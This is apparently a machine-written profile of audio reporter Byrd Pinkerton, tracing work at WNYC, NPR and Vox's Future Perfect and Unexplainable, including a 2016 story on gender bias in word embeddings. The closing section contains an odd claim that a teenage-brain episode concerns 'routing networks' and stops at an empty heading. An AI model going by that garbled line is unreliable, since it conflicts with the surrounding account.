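# Byrd Pinkerton's career in audio journalism at Vox

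## Public radio and a 2016 story about biased algorithms

Byrd Pinkerton is an audio reporter and producer at Vox, an American news outlet that specializes in explaining the news on its website and in podcasts. Pinkerton came to podcasting from public radio, first at the New York station WNYC and then at NPR, the national network whose programs and articles local stations carry. Vox's Future Perfect section covers ways to do the most good, and its podcast of the same name began in October 2018. In 2021, Pinkerton helped start *Unexplainable*, a Vox show about unanswered questions in science. According to Vox's *Unexplainable*, the team as of May 2026 was Noam Hassenfeld, Julia Longoria, Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott.

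Most of the evidence for a career like this comes from the credits at the end of an episode or in its notes, which list who did which job. A reporter finds the story, does the interviews and usually narrates the result. A producer shapes the recordings and script into a finished episode, and has often done the reporting too. An editor reviews drafts and asks for changes, and may have done none of the reporting. A host presents the show, sometimes by interviewing a reporter about work the host had no part in. One person can have several of these roles. The credits for The Webby Awards' *Unexplainable* (2023) list Pinkerton as "Producer and Reporter", Hassenfeld as host and senior producer, and Brian Resnick as science and health editor. Neither a producer credit for Pinkerton nor Hassenfeld's voice at the start of an episode is therefore enough on its own to establish who found the story.

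### From the WNYC archives to NPR

Pinkerton's earliest items date from the summer of 2015. WNYC's contributor page, *Byrd Pinkerton*, describes Pinkerton as a summer intern in the archives of WNYC and its parent organization, New York Public Radio. The first items listed there include a 1985 interview with the jazz composer Ornette Coleman and an eyewitness account of the bombing of Hiroshima. Another, unrelated to the archival tape, is a map of the city's hottest subway stations, for which WNYC took the temperature on 103 platforms during a single evening rush.

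The main product of the internship was Backtrack, a summer mini-series about old radio programs. Four episodes are dated 11 August 2015 and the fifth 20 August. The first, WNYC's *A Nation of Immigrants (Episode 1)* (2015), looks at a 26-part CBS series from 1938 that celebrated immigrants' contributions to the United States but had problems with stereotypes and its writers' competing agendas. The second covers educational docudramas of the 1940s and 50s, and the third a 1940s program about rehabilitating criminals through prison pig farms and plastic surgery. The fourth, WNYC's *This is the Truth! (Episode 4)*, is about a wartime propaganda show that repeatedly claimed to be truthful. The episode notes include the line "any presentation of information will have bias", and bias came up again a year later in the story about algorithms. The last, WNYC's *Pennies for Kenny (Episode 5)* (2015),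 follows the publicity around Elizabeth Kenny, an Australian nurse who treated polio with physical therapy when doctors were using splints and casts. Her institute raised money with radio plays, and she was also featured in comic books and a 1946 film.

It is unclear how much of the reporting on Backtrack was Pinkerton's own. WNYC links all five episodes to Pinkerton but gives no job title for any of them. The notes to the Kenny episode are written in the first person plural and thank three other people.

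By 2016 Pinkerton was at NPR. *#NPRreads* (2016), an NPR article of 30 July reprinted by the member station NHPR, gives Pinkerton's title as "News Assistant for Morning Edition", the weekday morning news program. In it, Pinkerton recommends a WNYC Archives piece about the old New York Aquarium and its electric eel.

The NPR pieces run from January to August 2016 and are mostly about schools, universities and books. In the first, fifth-graders recite Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech at the Lincoln Memorial, one line each. Later pieces cover first-year students who feel lost, the costs of college beyond the advertised price, the medieval roots of the university, and social media for children with special needs. Four are about children's reading. In May, NPR Illinois' *The Ultimate Latin Dictionary* (2016) covered a project in a Munich palace that scholars began in 1894 and hope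 to finish around 2050; they had reached the letter N. In July, WNYC's *The Uppermost Aristocracy of the Hoverfly Society* (2016) profiled Fredrik Sjöberg, an amateur entomologist who chose hoverflies because too much was already known about butterflies and beetles.

In February, just after President Obama pledged billions of dollars to teach children to code, Pinkerton covered a disagreement about whether coding was the right thing to teach in WUNC's *Should Computer Education Cover More Than Just Coding?* (2016). Lisa Singh, a professor at Georgetown University, wanted every student to learn to break a problem into steps and to know what an algorithm is and why it matters. Gene Chorba, a student who also recruited for a startup, thought most of what college courses teach goes unused, and looked for hires at hackathons instead. Pinkerton attended a 36-hour hackathon at Georgetown with more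 than 300 students, and ended the story with Jenny Mandl, a sophomore who needed both coursework and programming to build a robot that played tic-tac-toe from 3-D-printed parts, rubber bands and electrical tape.

### The word-embedding story

Pinkerton's first story about AI followed on 12 August 2016. The full text is in KBIA's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016). In it, Pinkerton quotes only Adam Kalai, a Microsoft researcher who had been working on bias in word embeddings with colleagues there and at Boston University. Their technical paper is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016).

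A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Kalai calls it "kind of like a dictionary for a computer". Pinkerton calls embeddings algorithms, which is a little loose, because an algorithm builds the table and programmers download the table itself. The research focused on a table made by running word2vec, a publicly available system, on a large body of Google News text. It covers three million English words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each. The numbers come entirely from which words occur near which others.

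The differences between words' lists of numbers can be meaningful. Man minus woman is roughly the same list as king minus queen. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", a program takes king, subtracts man, adds woman and finds the nearest word in the table, which is queen. The same arithmetic completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to X" with Japan. It also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with homemaker.

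Given "he is to she as X is to Y", with both X and Y blank, the program searches for pairs of words that are fairly close together and differ in the same direction as "he" and "she". Many of the pairs are unobjectionable, like king and queen or brother and sister. Pinkerton picked out some funnier ones, which matched "WTF" for he with "OMG" for she, and "kidney stone" with "pregnancy". A pair with "brilliant" for he and "lovely" for she was less funny.

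"Male nurse" appears in text several times more often than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find surprising. A simple count of adjacent words would therefore make nursing look like a man's job. An embedding draws on a word's wider context and places "nurse" closer to "female".

To explain the harm, Pinkerton imagined a technology company that receives thousands of résumés a day. A plain search for "computer programmer" finds only résumés containing that phrase. A search that uses an embedding also favors résumés with related terms such as "JavaScript" and "coding bootcamp", which is useful. But if the embedding also places maleness near computer programming, the search will rank men's résumés higher and women's lower.

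In the paper's version of the example, a search program picks up on an applicant's sex through first names. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a Carnegie Mellon University directory with 127 nearly identical student pages, and imagine a search for a computer science PhD student there. The table puts computer science terms closer to John than to Mary, so John's page would rank above an otherwise identical page for Mary. Both versions are hypothetical. The researchers measured the association in the table, not its effect in any employer's software.

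Pinkerton's résumé example reached other publications. Physics Today's *Weeding out gender bias in computer software* (2016) summarized the story the same day. A few months later, Boston University's own account of the research, *Is Your Computer Sexist?*, used the example and credited NPR. Pinkerton also wrote that applications from black candidates would sink in the same way, but that claim had less support. The paper concentrates on gender, and when Boston University wrote about the project, the team had only begun to look at racial bias in news articles.

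### Subtracting gender

The NPR story came with a graphic by Kalai that reduces the 300 dimensions to two. Words with masculine associations in the table are on the right, and those with feminine associations are on the left. Words like "mother" and "uncle" are below a dividing line, and a caption in WBUR's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* describes them as words that generally should be gendered. "Nurse," "sassy" and "computer programmer" are above the line, and the researchers wanted to move them to the middle.

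Suppose a table has just two numbers per word, with he at (3, 4), she at (−1, 1), computer programmer at (2, 4) and homemaker at (−2, 1.5). The analogy is programmer minus he plus she, which gives (−2, 1), and the nearest word is homemaker.

Now find the gender direction. He minus she is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1: g = (0.8, 0.6). To see how far a word lies along g, multiply the matching numbers and add. For computer programmer that is 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4. Then subtract that much of g from the word. Four times g is (3.2, 2.4), and (2, 4) minus (3.2, 2.4) leaves (−1.2, 1.6). In symbols, the new word is w − (w · g)g. Multiplying and adding also serves as the measure of how similar two words are, so it is easy to check the result:

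| Word | Before | Amount along g | After | Similarity to he and she, before | Similarity to he and she, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer programmer | (2, 4) | 4 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 22 and 2 | 2.8 and 2.8 |
| homemaker | (−2, 1.5) | −0.7 | (−1.44, 1.92) | 0 and 3.5 | 3.36 and 3.36 |

Each occupation is now exactly as close to "he" as to "she". The remaining difference between the two occupations is at right angles to the gender direction, so they no longer form a he-she pair.

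The real procedure uses several pairs, such as she-he and mother-father, to find the direction, and rescales every word's vector to length 1. Removing one direction out of 300 removes far less of a word's meaning than removing one out of two. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender, so queen stays closer to woman than to man. Venkatesh Saligrama of the Boston University team explained that a program can start from some examples and predict which other words need the treatment, so nobody has to sort the whole vocabulary by hand. Somebody still has to choose the examples, which is as much a judgment about language and society as a technical step.

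To test the result, the researchers asked ten U.S. workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate each analogy the table produced. An analogy counted as a stereotype if at least five workers said it was. By that standard, 19% of the top 150 analogies were stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it.

The researchers also looked for a subtler problem they call indirect bias, in which two gender-neutral words are close because both are associated with the same gender. In the original table, the occupations most strongly tied to softball rather than football were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. By the paper's measure, gender accounted for 67% of receptionist's link to softball. After the correction, the list was pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator, which is better but still a bit odd.

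The method later turned out to handle this indirect kind of bias poorly. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original table and had a program sort the corrected versions into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the old male-female split for 92.5% of the words, so the method had hidden much of the bias without removing it. "Nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words that had once leaned female.

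In 2016, Kalai told Pinkerton that the team was offering a technique and had deliberately not supplied a corrected table, because computer scientists were "not going to choose" which biases are good and which are bad. Someone targeting certain health advertisements might want to keep the gender associations, and someone studying prejudice would.

Kalai's complaint was about programmers who never make that choice. Pinkerton ends the story by paraphrasing it: people use embeddings "as a black box piece of code", plugging them into larger programs without considering which biases are inside or whether they belong there. A black box in this sense is code that nobody checked. Anyone could look inside, and Kalai's team found the bias with little more than subtraction and multiplication. By the time Vox made a series called The Black Box in 2023, the phrase had taken on a second, more troubling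 meaning, an AI model that nobody can fully explain. The engineers who build such a model can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

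## Producing The Impact, Future Perfect and Unexplainable

Before *Unexplainable*, Pinkerton worked on two other Vox podcasts, *The Impact*, about how policies affect people, and *Future Perfect*.

Pinkerton probably worked on *The Impact*, but the evidence is thin and doesn't show which seasons or episodes. It comes from Podchaser, a directory of podcast credits, where Pinkerton's profile includes the line "has produced and reported for three seasons of the podcasts" *The Impact* and *Future Perfect*. That could mean three seasons of each show or three altogether, and the profile gives no dates. Podchaser's page for *Future Perfect* has the same text, so it doesn't provide separate confirmation. *Future Perfect* had three numbered seasons, which makes three of each possible, but Vox included Pinkerton's name in the episode notes of only one season.

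Podchaser is also unreliable on details. Its *Unexplainable* page lists six hosts, including Pinkerton and a New York real estate investor who shares Brian Resnick's surname but has no obvious connection to the show. The page also lists Jillian Weinberger as senior producer and host of *The Impact* and as an editor on *Unexplainable*, so the two shows seem to have shared at least one person besides Pinkerton.

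### Three seasons of Future Perfect

Vox advertised *Future Perfect* to listeners of *The Impact* with a short preview, *Introducing Future Perfect*, which names only the host, Dylan Matthews. Matthews also runs the Future Perfect section, as Walt Hickey notes in *Dylan Matthews on Future Perfect Season 3*.

The first season's eight episodes ran from 15 October to 28 November 2018, and all have titles beginning with "How". Vox's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future Perfect* has the episode notes. In the opener, Matthews describes donating a kidney to a stranger in 2016 and uses the story to introduce effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Several later episodes also pair a person with a policy question. Karianne Jackson, who worked for North Dakota's prison system, visits a Norwegian prison with cottages and no bars, and wonders how much of it could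 work at home. Andrew Tsui argues for ikejime, a Japanese method of killing fish instantly, saying it is kinder and makes the fish taste better. Another episode is about whether to add small amounts of lithium to drinking water, since places with more of it seem to have fewer suicides. Its reading list includes a study that casts doubt on the link.

Season 2 ran from May to July 2019 and was about how philanthropy clashes with democracy. It began with Andrew Carnegie, who gave America libraries after running brutal steel mills, then covered the John M. Olin Foundation, which helped create the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. A third episode was about the Ford and Rockefeller foundations' push for sterilization in India in the 1950s and 60s, which the Indian government expanded into a mass campaign in 1975. The season also criticized small donors, with an episode on parent-teacher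 associations in rich districts that keep money away from poorer children. The last episode that summer had little to do with the theme and was about whether going back to the Moon was worth the cost. It compared lunar geology with an expedition to Greenland almost a century earlier, whose results looked minor at the time but later helped scientists understand global warming.

Vox named no producer in the notes to either season. Any claim that Pinkerton worked on them therefore rests on Podchaser's ambiguous line.

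Pinkerton may have helped make the one episode about AI, *Who's afraid of killer robots?* (2019), the sixth of *Future Perfect*'s second season, but has no credit on it. None of the *Future Perfect* episodes that credit Pinkerton is about AI. The 2019 episode starts from the question of what charity someone would fund if they cared about people living a million years from now. Matthews's guest is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who wants the world to take threats such as AI seriously. The reading list includes a piece by Vox's Kelsey Piper on the risks, a survey of when experts expect AI to overtake human intelligence, and a critique of the concern by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

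*The Way Through*, a separate series of eight interviews, came out in July and August 2020, between the second and third seasons. The hosts, Vox writers Sean Illing and Sigal Samuel, looked to philosophy and religion for ways of coping with the pandemic. Vox credited no producer for the first four interviews and named Jackson Bierfeldt as producer and editor of the rest. One guest, Nikki Mirghafori, was an AI researcher, but the conversation was about contemplating death.

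### What Pinkerton did in season 3

The third season was about meat and factory farming. Its eight episodes, three hosted by Matthews and five by Samuel, ran from 16 September to 4 November 2020. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that researches and promotes effective ways to help animals, supported the season financially, and Vox disclosed this in every episode's notes. The subjects included North Carolina's open lagoons of pig waste, faster production lines in meatpacking plants, and a rancher's adviser on the edge of the Amazon who was trying to cut emissions from cattle.

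The notes to three of the eight episodes list Pinkerton as "podcast producer, Vox" under the heading "Featuring", which Vox otherwise used for guests. If Vox had also credited the season's producer there, Pinkerton's name would presumably appear every week. Pinkerton was therefore probably on the air in these three episodes, and may have produced others without a printed credit.

The first is "Chicken Big", from 30 September. Craig Watts began raising chickens for Perdue Farms in 1992, expecting a good profit. He ended up hundreds of thousands of dollars in debt and could not bargain for better terms, because no other company was there to buy the birds. In 2010 the Justice Department announced it would investigate how big poultry companies dealt with their growers, and farmers like Watts saw a chance to change the balance of power. The episode follows their attempt and what happened over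 the next ten years.

Leah Douglas, a reporter at the Food and Environment Reporting Network, tells most of this story. She had recently investigated the industry's treatment of farmers with Christopher Leonard, who wrote a book on the subject. Only Pinkerton and Douglas are listed under "Featuring", and Matthews is the host. Pinkerton most likely interviewed Douglas and built the episode around her answers. Vox also linked to the Justice Department's public workshops and to a rebuttal from the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade group.

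Pinkerton's role looks larger in "How to prevent a factory farmed pandemic", from 21 October, because no outside reporter took part. Vox's *Future Perfect* lists Pinkerton with two scientists, Martha Nelson, an epidemiologist at the National Institutes of Health, and Juergen Richt, a professor of veterinary medicine at Kansas State University. Nelson warns that pig farms are playing Russian roulette with dangerous strains of influenza. The episode explains why giant farms are so likely to breed a pandemic virus and spread it to people, then discusses possible fixes, including a pig that resists the virus, a universal vaccine and changes to how farms raise meat.

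Here Pinkerton most likely did the interviews and then talked Samuel, the host, through them. But the story may have been Samuel's idea. Samuel had written a long explainer on the pandemic risks of factory farms earlier that year, and Vox's video team had also covered the subject.

The third credit, on a 14 October episode about antibiotic resistance, is doubtful. According to the episode description, public health researchers Lance Price and Cindy Liu explain the problem, but the "Featuring" list omits them and has Pinkerton, Nelson and Richt instead. The pandemic episode a week later has the same list, so somebody at Vox probably pasted in the wrong one.

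The last confirmed date for Pinkerton's work on the show is therefore 21 October 2020. When *Future Perfect* returned in April 2021 with three interviews about climate change, Sofi LaLonde produced all three. Pinkerton's regular work on the show must have stopped between those dates, most likely when season 3 finished, since *Unexplainable* was under way by then. The two teams worked together again in March 2025, when Vox ran the AI series *Good Robot* in the *Future Perfect* feed.

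### Starting Unexplainable

Podcast Business Journal's *NEW: Unexplainable* (2021) described the podcast as a weekly show hosted by Noam Hassenfeld and gave its release date as 10 March 2021. The feed starts on 19 February, presumably because of the trailer. On 16 March, Vox also put an episode about the sense of smell in the *Future Perfect* feed to attract that show's listeners to *Unexplainable*.

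The announcement mentioned only Hassenfeld. Three years later, The Webby Awards listed Hassenfeld, Pinkerton and Resnick as co-creators in its 2024 credits. According to Podchaser, Hassenfeld was a musician and former producer of NPR's *Latino USA* who also did scoring and sound design for Vox. Resnick was Vox's senior science reporter and later became an editorial manager at *Science* magazine. Pinkerton brought experience making narrative podcasts, though Hassenfeld had also produced audio.

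Sean Rameswaram, who co-created Vox's daily news podcast, *Today, Explained*, in 2018, also had some influence on the show. As creative director, Rameswaram worked to bring the podcast's style to new projects, including *Unexplainable*, according to WNYC Studios' *Sean Rameswaram*. That style combines clear explanation with personality, jokes and the occasional original song. The 2024 credits don't list Rameswaram as a co-creator of *Unexplainable*.

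The Webbys are annual prizes for work on the internet. *Unexplainable* had two wins in 2023 and a nomination in 2024, both years as a science and education podcast. Winners give a five-word speech, and in 2023 the Vox Media Podcast Network's was "Fund Trans-inclusive Reproductive Health Research." The two sets of credits give different titles for almost everyone:

| Team member | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
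| Noam Hassenfeld | Host and Senior Producer | Host & Co-Creator |
| Byrd Pinkerton | Producer and Reporter | Sr. Producer & Co-Creator |
| Brian Resnick | Science and Health Editor | Sr. Producer & Co-Creator |
| Meradith Hoddinott | Senior Producer | Supervising Producer |
| Mandy Nguyen | Producer | Producer |
| Cristian Ayala | Engineer | Engineer & Sound Designer |

Vox may have promoted Pinkerton from producer to senior producer between these credits, but I wouldn't date a promotion from them alone.

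Over the same year, Resnick went from editor to senior producer and Hassenfeld's "Senior Producer" title disappeared, which suggests that the entry forms described people's roles loosely. "Co-Creator" refers to the show's beginnings in 2021 and isn't a new job. Pinkerton kept reporting after "Reporter" was dropped from the title, and Vox's 2024 description of the show calls Pinkerton, Hoddinott and Nguyen the "all-star team of reporters" who work with Hassenfeld.

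### The show in 2026

By 2026 *Unexplainable* was coming out on Mondays and Wednesdays instead of once a week. At least six of the 20 episodes that Vox released between 23 February and 20 May were repeats, reworked older stories or episodes from other podcasts. The episode notes usually name the guests but not the reporter or producer, so it is hard to tell from them which episodes were Pinkerton's.

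In July, Netflix bought exclusive rights to video versions of *Unexplainable*, according to Variety's *Netflix Inks Exclusive Deal for Video Episodes of Vox Media Podcasts 'Unexplainable'* (2026). James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems owned the Vox Media Podcast Network by then. Netflix has since listed 20 video episodes, most 20 to 25 minutes long, and categorizes them as interviews.

Vox also changed its description of the show, from one host and a team of reporters to a team of four that includes Pinkerton. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, still carried that wording alongside episodes from November 2026. But Julia Longoria, another of the four, had signed off from the show on 30 March, so Vox had evidently not kept the list up to date, and it is weak evidence that Pinkerton was still there in the fall. The description doesn't include job titles, and Pinkerton's most recent dated title is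 still the one from 2024, "Sr. Producer & Co-Creator".

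## Science reporting for Unexplainable

Spoken credits on *Unexplainable* and bylined Vox articles together confirm that Pinkerton reported stories on sea stars, pregnancy and animal grief. The credits, at the end of each episode, usually name its reporter, unlike the printed notes. Machine transcripts of the show tend to spell the name "Bird Pinkerton".

### Sea star wasting disease

On 4 August 2025, Vox published an article by Pinkerton about a disease that had been killing sea stars on North America's Pacific coast for 12 years. It opens with Drew Harvell remembering December 2013, when the shore was "like a battleground". Harvell co-wrote the study that prompted the article, so the first person to appear in it has a stake in the study's result.

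The die-off was already obvious that September, when a marine photographer reported diseased sea stars north of Vancouver. They looked deflated, their arms had fallen off, and some had dissolved into goo. Undark's *The Long Quest to Uncover a Sea Star Killing Bacteria* (2025) follows the disease from the Washington coast south to Baja California and north to Alaska. The disease even killed sea stars in the Seattle and Vancouver aquariums, which pumped in ocean water.

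More than 20 species suffered, and the pizza-sized sunflower sea star suffered most. Over 5 billion of them died, about 90% of the species' global population, according to KUOW's *Scientists crack the case of the melting sea stars*. The "millions" in Vox's headline is a big understatement. Sunflower stars eat sea urchins, which eat kelp. In one British Columbia study, the number of medium-sized urchins rose 311% over two years and kelp density fell 30%.

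Ian Hewson, a marine scientist at Cornell University, led the early search for a microbe that might cause sea star wasting. The University of Texas Marine Science Institute's *Why Are Sea Stars Wasting Away?* describes the main experiment. Hewson's team put tissue from sick stars through a filter that stopped bacteria but let viruses through, then injected the liquid into healthy stars, which began wasting too. The researchers found a new densovirus in the liquid. They looked for it in more than 400 wild stars, and sicker ones generally had more of it.

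Hewson's team published a paper in 2014 linking a virus to sea star wasting, but couldn't repeat the result. In two years of experiments, sea stars injected with the virus stayed healthy, and from 2018 the team refuted most of its own findings. Hewson considered algae, heat waves and ammonium as other possible causes, moved on to other projects in 2021, and eventually decided that wasting wasn't an infectious disease.

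In *Vibrio pectenicida strain FHCF-3 is a causative agent of sea star wasting*, Prentice, Crandall and colleagues (2025) went back to passing the disease from sick stars to healthy ones. Between 2021 and 2024 they ran seven experiments on sunflower stars, keeping each animal in its own tank after at least two weeks of quarantine. At first they exposed the animals to blended tissue, tank water or coelomic fluid (the liquid in the body cavity) from sick stars. Of the 50 exposed stars, 46 twisted their arms, shed them and died, typically in under two weeks. Another 60 control stars got heat-treated material, or water from the tank of a star that had received it, and none of them died or lost an arm.

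The researchers also repeated the filtering step, and this time none of the 19 sea stars injected with filtered material got sick, which suggested that the cause was larger than a virus.

In a January 2024 meeting, Melanie Prentice and Alyssa Gehman were comparing the microbes in sick and healthy sea stars. Both groups had plenty of *Vibrio*, a genus of bacteria found all over the ocean. Gehman suggested splitting the data by species, and *Vibrio pectenicida* stood out as a possible cause of the disease. In the published results, it made up 23–99% of the bacterial DNA sequences from sick sea stars and less than 1% of those from healthy ones.

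A bacterium can be common in sick animals just because it grows well on dying tissue. To show that this one was a cause, the team followed Koch's postulates, a set of tests in which researchers isolate a microbe from a sick animal, grow it alone, give it to healthy animals, and recover it from them when they fall ill. All six sea stars injected with about ten million live bacteria died within a week, while six injected with heat-killed bacteria survived. Of the 14 given roughly 100,000 or 1,000 bacteria, 13 died, after 6–11 days at the higher dose and 11–16 days at the lower one.

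The evidence from the sea was less clear. In May 2023, the researchers found no *V. pectenicida* in 25 healthy-looking stars at five sites in British Columbia's fjords. By October, two of the sites had outbreaks. The bacterium was in six of the seven sick stars tested there, but also in 74% of the normal-looking ones, compared with about 16% at the unaffected sites. Prentice and colleagues think many of the normal-looking stars near outbreaks were already infected, which is plausible given how fast the disease moves.

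Some scientists were unconvinced. Hewson told Undark that lost and twisted arms could be a stress response to bacteria being injected into a sea star's equivalent of blood. Craig Nelson, a microbial oceanographer at the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa, objected that almost any microbe can kill at a high enough concentration. Gehman replied that fluid from healthy stars also contains bacteria, and stars injected with it had stayed healthy.

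Gehman's reply only partly answers the objection, because that fluid presumably had far fewer live bacteria than the cultures did. The same dose of a different live *Vibrio* would have been a better control. On the other hand, about 1,000 bacteria were enough to kill six of seven stars, which is a small dose. Stars also died after contact with only water from a sick star's tank, so the disease can spread without an injection. The team didn't show that the pure culture can spread it that way, since they injected every star that received the culture.

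Eleven days after Pinkerton's article, *When bacteria meet many arms* (Hewson, 2025) set out a more detailed objection based on samples from the original die-off. Hewson found *V. pectenicida* in samples from sick sunflower stars in public aquariums in 2013, which supports the new study, but not in other species collected at the same time, including at sites of mass mortality. Hewson also tested the old samples for other bacterial DNA, to check that a negative result didn't just mean the sample had decayed. In a separate experiment on ochre stars, the bacterium increased sharply on the animals' surfaces a day before lesions appeared, but was only sometimes present in their coelomic fluid.

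Hewson concluded that the bacterium may cause disease in sunflower stars, perhaps as an opportunist after something else has gone wrong, but can't cause all wasting in all species. Puzzlingly, Hewson also found it in stars that had become sick in earlier experiments after being injected with filtered tissue. If bacteria were slipping through the filter, that might explain why researchers first suspected a virus.

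The disagreement is mostly about how far the result extends. Prentice and colleagues tested only sunflower stars, and they call the bacterium "a causative agent" in their title but "the causative agent" by the end of the paper. In Science News' *The mystery of melting sea stars may finally be solved*, Hewson said the finding could help people who raise sunflower stars in captivity, since antibiotics could target the bacterium. Vox's headline, which an editor may have written, also used the careful wording "a cause", while PBS's *Researchers say they have identified the mysterious killer* (2025) was bolder.

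Blackwood, King and colleagues (2026), including Gehman, write in *Microbe Profile* that it is still unknown how the bacterium spreads, how it makes sea stars sick and what role temperature plays.

### Cells that stay after pregnancy

Unexplainable's *The cells we share* (2026) is about cells that move from a fetus into the pregnant parent and can stay there for decades. Pinkerton reported and produced the episode, and Brian Resnick, Catherine Wells and Meradith Hoddinott edited it. Vox ran it as a repeat on 1 June 2026, with an introduction by Pinkerton explaining that it came from a series on pregnancy and parenting a few years earlier.

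Biologists call the phenomenon microchimerism. Gammill and Nelson define it in *Naturally acquired microchimerism* as a small number of cells, or DNA, in one individual that came from a genetically different one. Pinkerton's two expert sources are J. Lee Nelson, who has worked on the subject since the 1990s, and Amy Boddy, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Pinkerton shares what they said with Pinkerton's mother, who hopes the cells are "behaving themselves".

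Boddy says fetal cells can be as rare as one in a million. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, so that would still be 30 million fetal cells. Many are probably stem cells, which can develop into other kinds. They cross the placenta into the parent's bloodstream, end up in the heart, lungs or brain, and turn into the type of cell around them. The immune system clears many but not all of them.

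A baby's cells may do nothing in the mother's body. One reason to think they help is that researchers have found them in the scar from a cesarean section. But this is weak evidence, because it isn't clear that the scar has more of them than the rest of her body.

The mouse experiments provide better evidence. Researchers breed mice so that some fetuses have fluorescent cells, then track those cells through the mother's body. In one study, fetal cells traveled to the mother's injured ear, and in another, they traveled to an injured heart. This might help explain why some heart problems that develop during pregnancy later go away on their own. Still, the cells' arrival at an injury doesn't prove that they help it heal. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar injuries with and without the cells.

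The argument that fetal cells cause harm is mostly about autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Women get these diseases more often than men, and some studies have found the risk of certain ones rises after the reproductive years. A fetal cell usually shares half its DNA with the parent, so the immune system might leave it alone until the cell makes an unfamiliar protein years later. Boddy wonders whether "autoimmune" would be the right word for an attack on somebody else's cells.

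Researchers have found fetal cells in the tissue of people with autoimmune diseases, but don't know whether those people would have become ill anyway. The cancer research is mixed, with some papers reporting more fetal cells in women with cancer and others suggesting that the cells are fighting the tumor. Pinkerton warns listeners with an autoimmune disease not to assume that pregnancy caused it.

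Nelson blames the slow progress on technique and funding. Researchers can't put fluorescent tracers in human fetuses, and mice are an imperfect substitute, partly because they routinely carry about eight pups at once. The cells are hard to find in human tissue because they are rare and share half their DNA with the cells around them.

Cells also pass between mother and fetus in both directions, so a woman can carry cells from her children, her mother and possibly her grandmother. A researcher who finds a cell that isn't the woman's own has to work out whose it is. Pinkerton suspects that nobody will ever fully sort this out.

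### Animal grief

Pinkerton reported and produced *Is animal grief real?*, an Unexplainable episode edited by Resnick and Hoddinott that ran on 17 November 2025. In 2018 a killer whale carried her dead calf for 17 days, and news anchors and politicians called this grief. Pinkerton asked three researchers whether that was the right word.

Jennifer Vonk, who studies how animals think, says there isn't enough evidence that animals grieve. By Vonk's definition, grief involves understanding that a loss is permanent, and nobody has shown that animals have an abstract idea of death. During the interview, Vonk's eyes watered from allergies, and Vonk pointed out that this would look just like grief from the outside.

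Vonk's main example is a set of experiments on whether chimpanzees know when someone can see them. The chimps begged for treats from researchers who faced them and not from those who had turned their backs, much as a person would. But they also begged from researchers in blindfolds. If the experiments had stopped before the blindfold test, the chimps would have seemed to understand more about eyes than they did. The example is a good reason to distrust untested resemblances between animal and human behavior, though it doesn't show that whales lack grief.

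Jessica Pierce, a bioethicist, thinks researchers should call it grief. She argues that someone giving a dog electric shocks could record its muscle contractions and cortisol levels and miss the most important fact, that the dog is suffering. Pinkerton took this argument back to Vonk, who answered that physical pain is easier to recognize than grief.

Pierce also argues that grief is unlikely to have evolved in only one species. That seems a fair reason to look for it in other animals, though it can't show whether a particular whale is grieving. Pierce says that using the word "grief" lets researchers ask whether social animals grieve more than solitary ones, and how grief could benefit a goose that loses weight and doesn't look for a new mate.

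Susana Monsó, a philosopher and animal ethicist, would rather study animdal reactions to death that don't look human. A stork may throw one of its chicks out of the nest, apparently when there isn't enough food for all of them. Pet dogs sometimes eat the face of an owner who has died, even within an hour of the death, while wild dogs go for the torso, where the nutritious organs are. Since pet dogs pay so much attention to human faces, Monsó speculates that eating the face might be a way of dealing with the loss. Another possible explanation is that clothes cover the rest of the body.

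Pinkerton finds all three positions "pretty compelling" and doesn't choose between them. The pregnancy episode is similar. Both episodes start with an appealing story about a parent and child, rely on two or three academics, and spend much of the time on why the evidence is hard to get. The objections come from people who take the subject seriously, like Boddy, who thinks fetal cells probably do something but admits they could "just be hanging out". Unlike the sea star article, neither episode depends on a new discovery.

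### Other stories

Pinkerton's other recent articles for Vox are also about natural science, with a few on psychology and prehistory. *How sensitive is Greenland's ice to a warming world?* (2025) begins at Camp Century, a base that the US Army carved into the ice sheet in the late 1950s, where researchers drilled down almost a mile. Earlier in 2025, Pinkerton wrote about a project in Iceland that could improve volcano forecasts and about a changing ecosystem at the edge of the ocean. Two articles from late 2024 are about why people love to scare themselves and why anyone thought Neanderthals weren't smart.

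The podcast directory StationLM lists Pinkerton on several more episodes from the fall of 2025. On 1 October Pinkerton interviewed the science journalist Mindy Weisberger about fungi and parasites that take control of insects. An episode on 27 October was about why people enjoy fear, and in a game-show episode two days later Pinkerton presented a mystery about freshwater mussels. Two December episodes covered the teenage brain.

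StationLM's descriptions are machine-written and list Pinkerton variously as host, co-host and producer, so they are better evidence of who was on the air than of who did the reporting. The evidence that Pinkerton reported the insect story is stronger, because Pinkerton also has the byline on a 13 October Vox article about Weisberger's work.

Pinkerton's only confirmed reporting credit for 2026 is on the June repeat of *The cells we share*. The episode's introduction indicates that Pinkerton was on the show that month, but the reporting was already a few years old.

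## Pinkerton's part in Vox's podcasts about AI

*Unexplainable* has made at least two series about AI, and there is no evidence that Pinkerton reported either. Pinkerton helped edit the first of the two episodes of *The Black Box* (2023) and has no credit in the opening episode of *Good Robot* (2025). Since the 2016 word-embedding story, Pinkerton's closest reporting to AI seems to be a December 2025 episode about teenage brains, which is mostly about neuroscience and routing networks.

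### The Black Box

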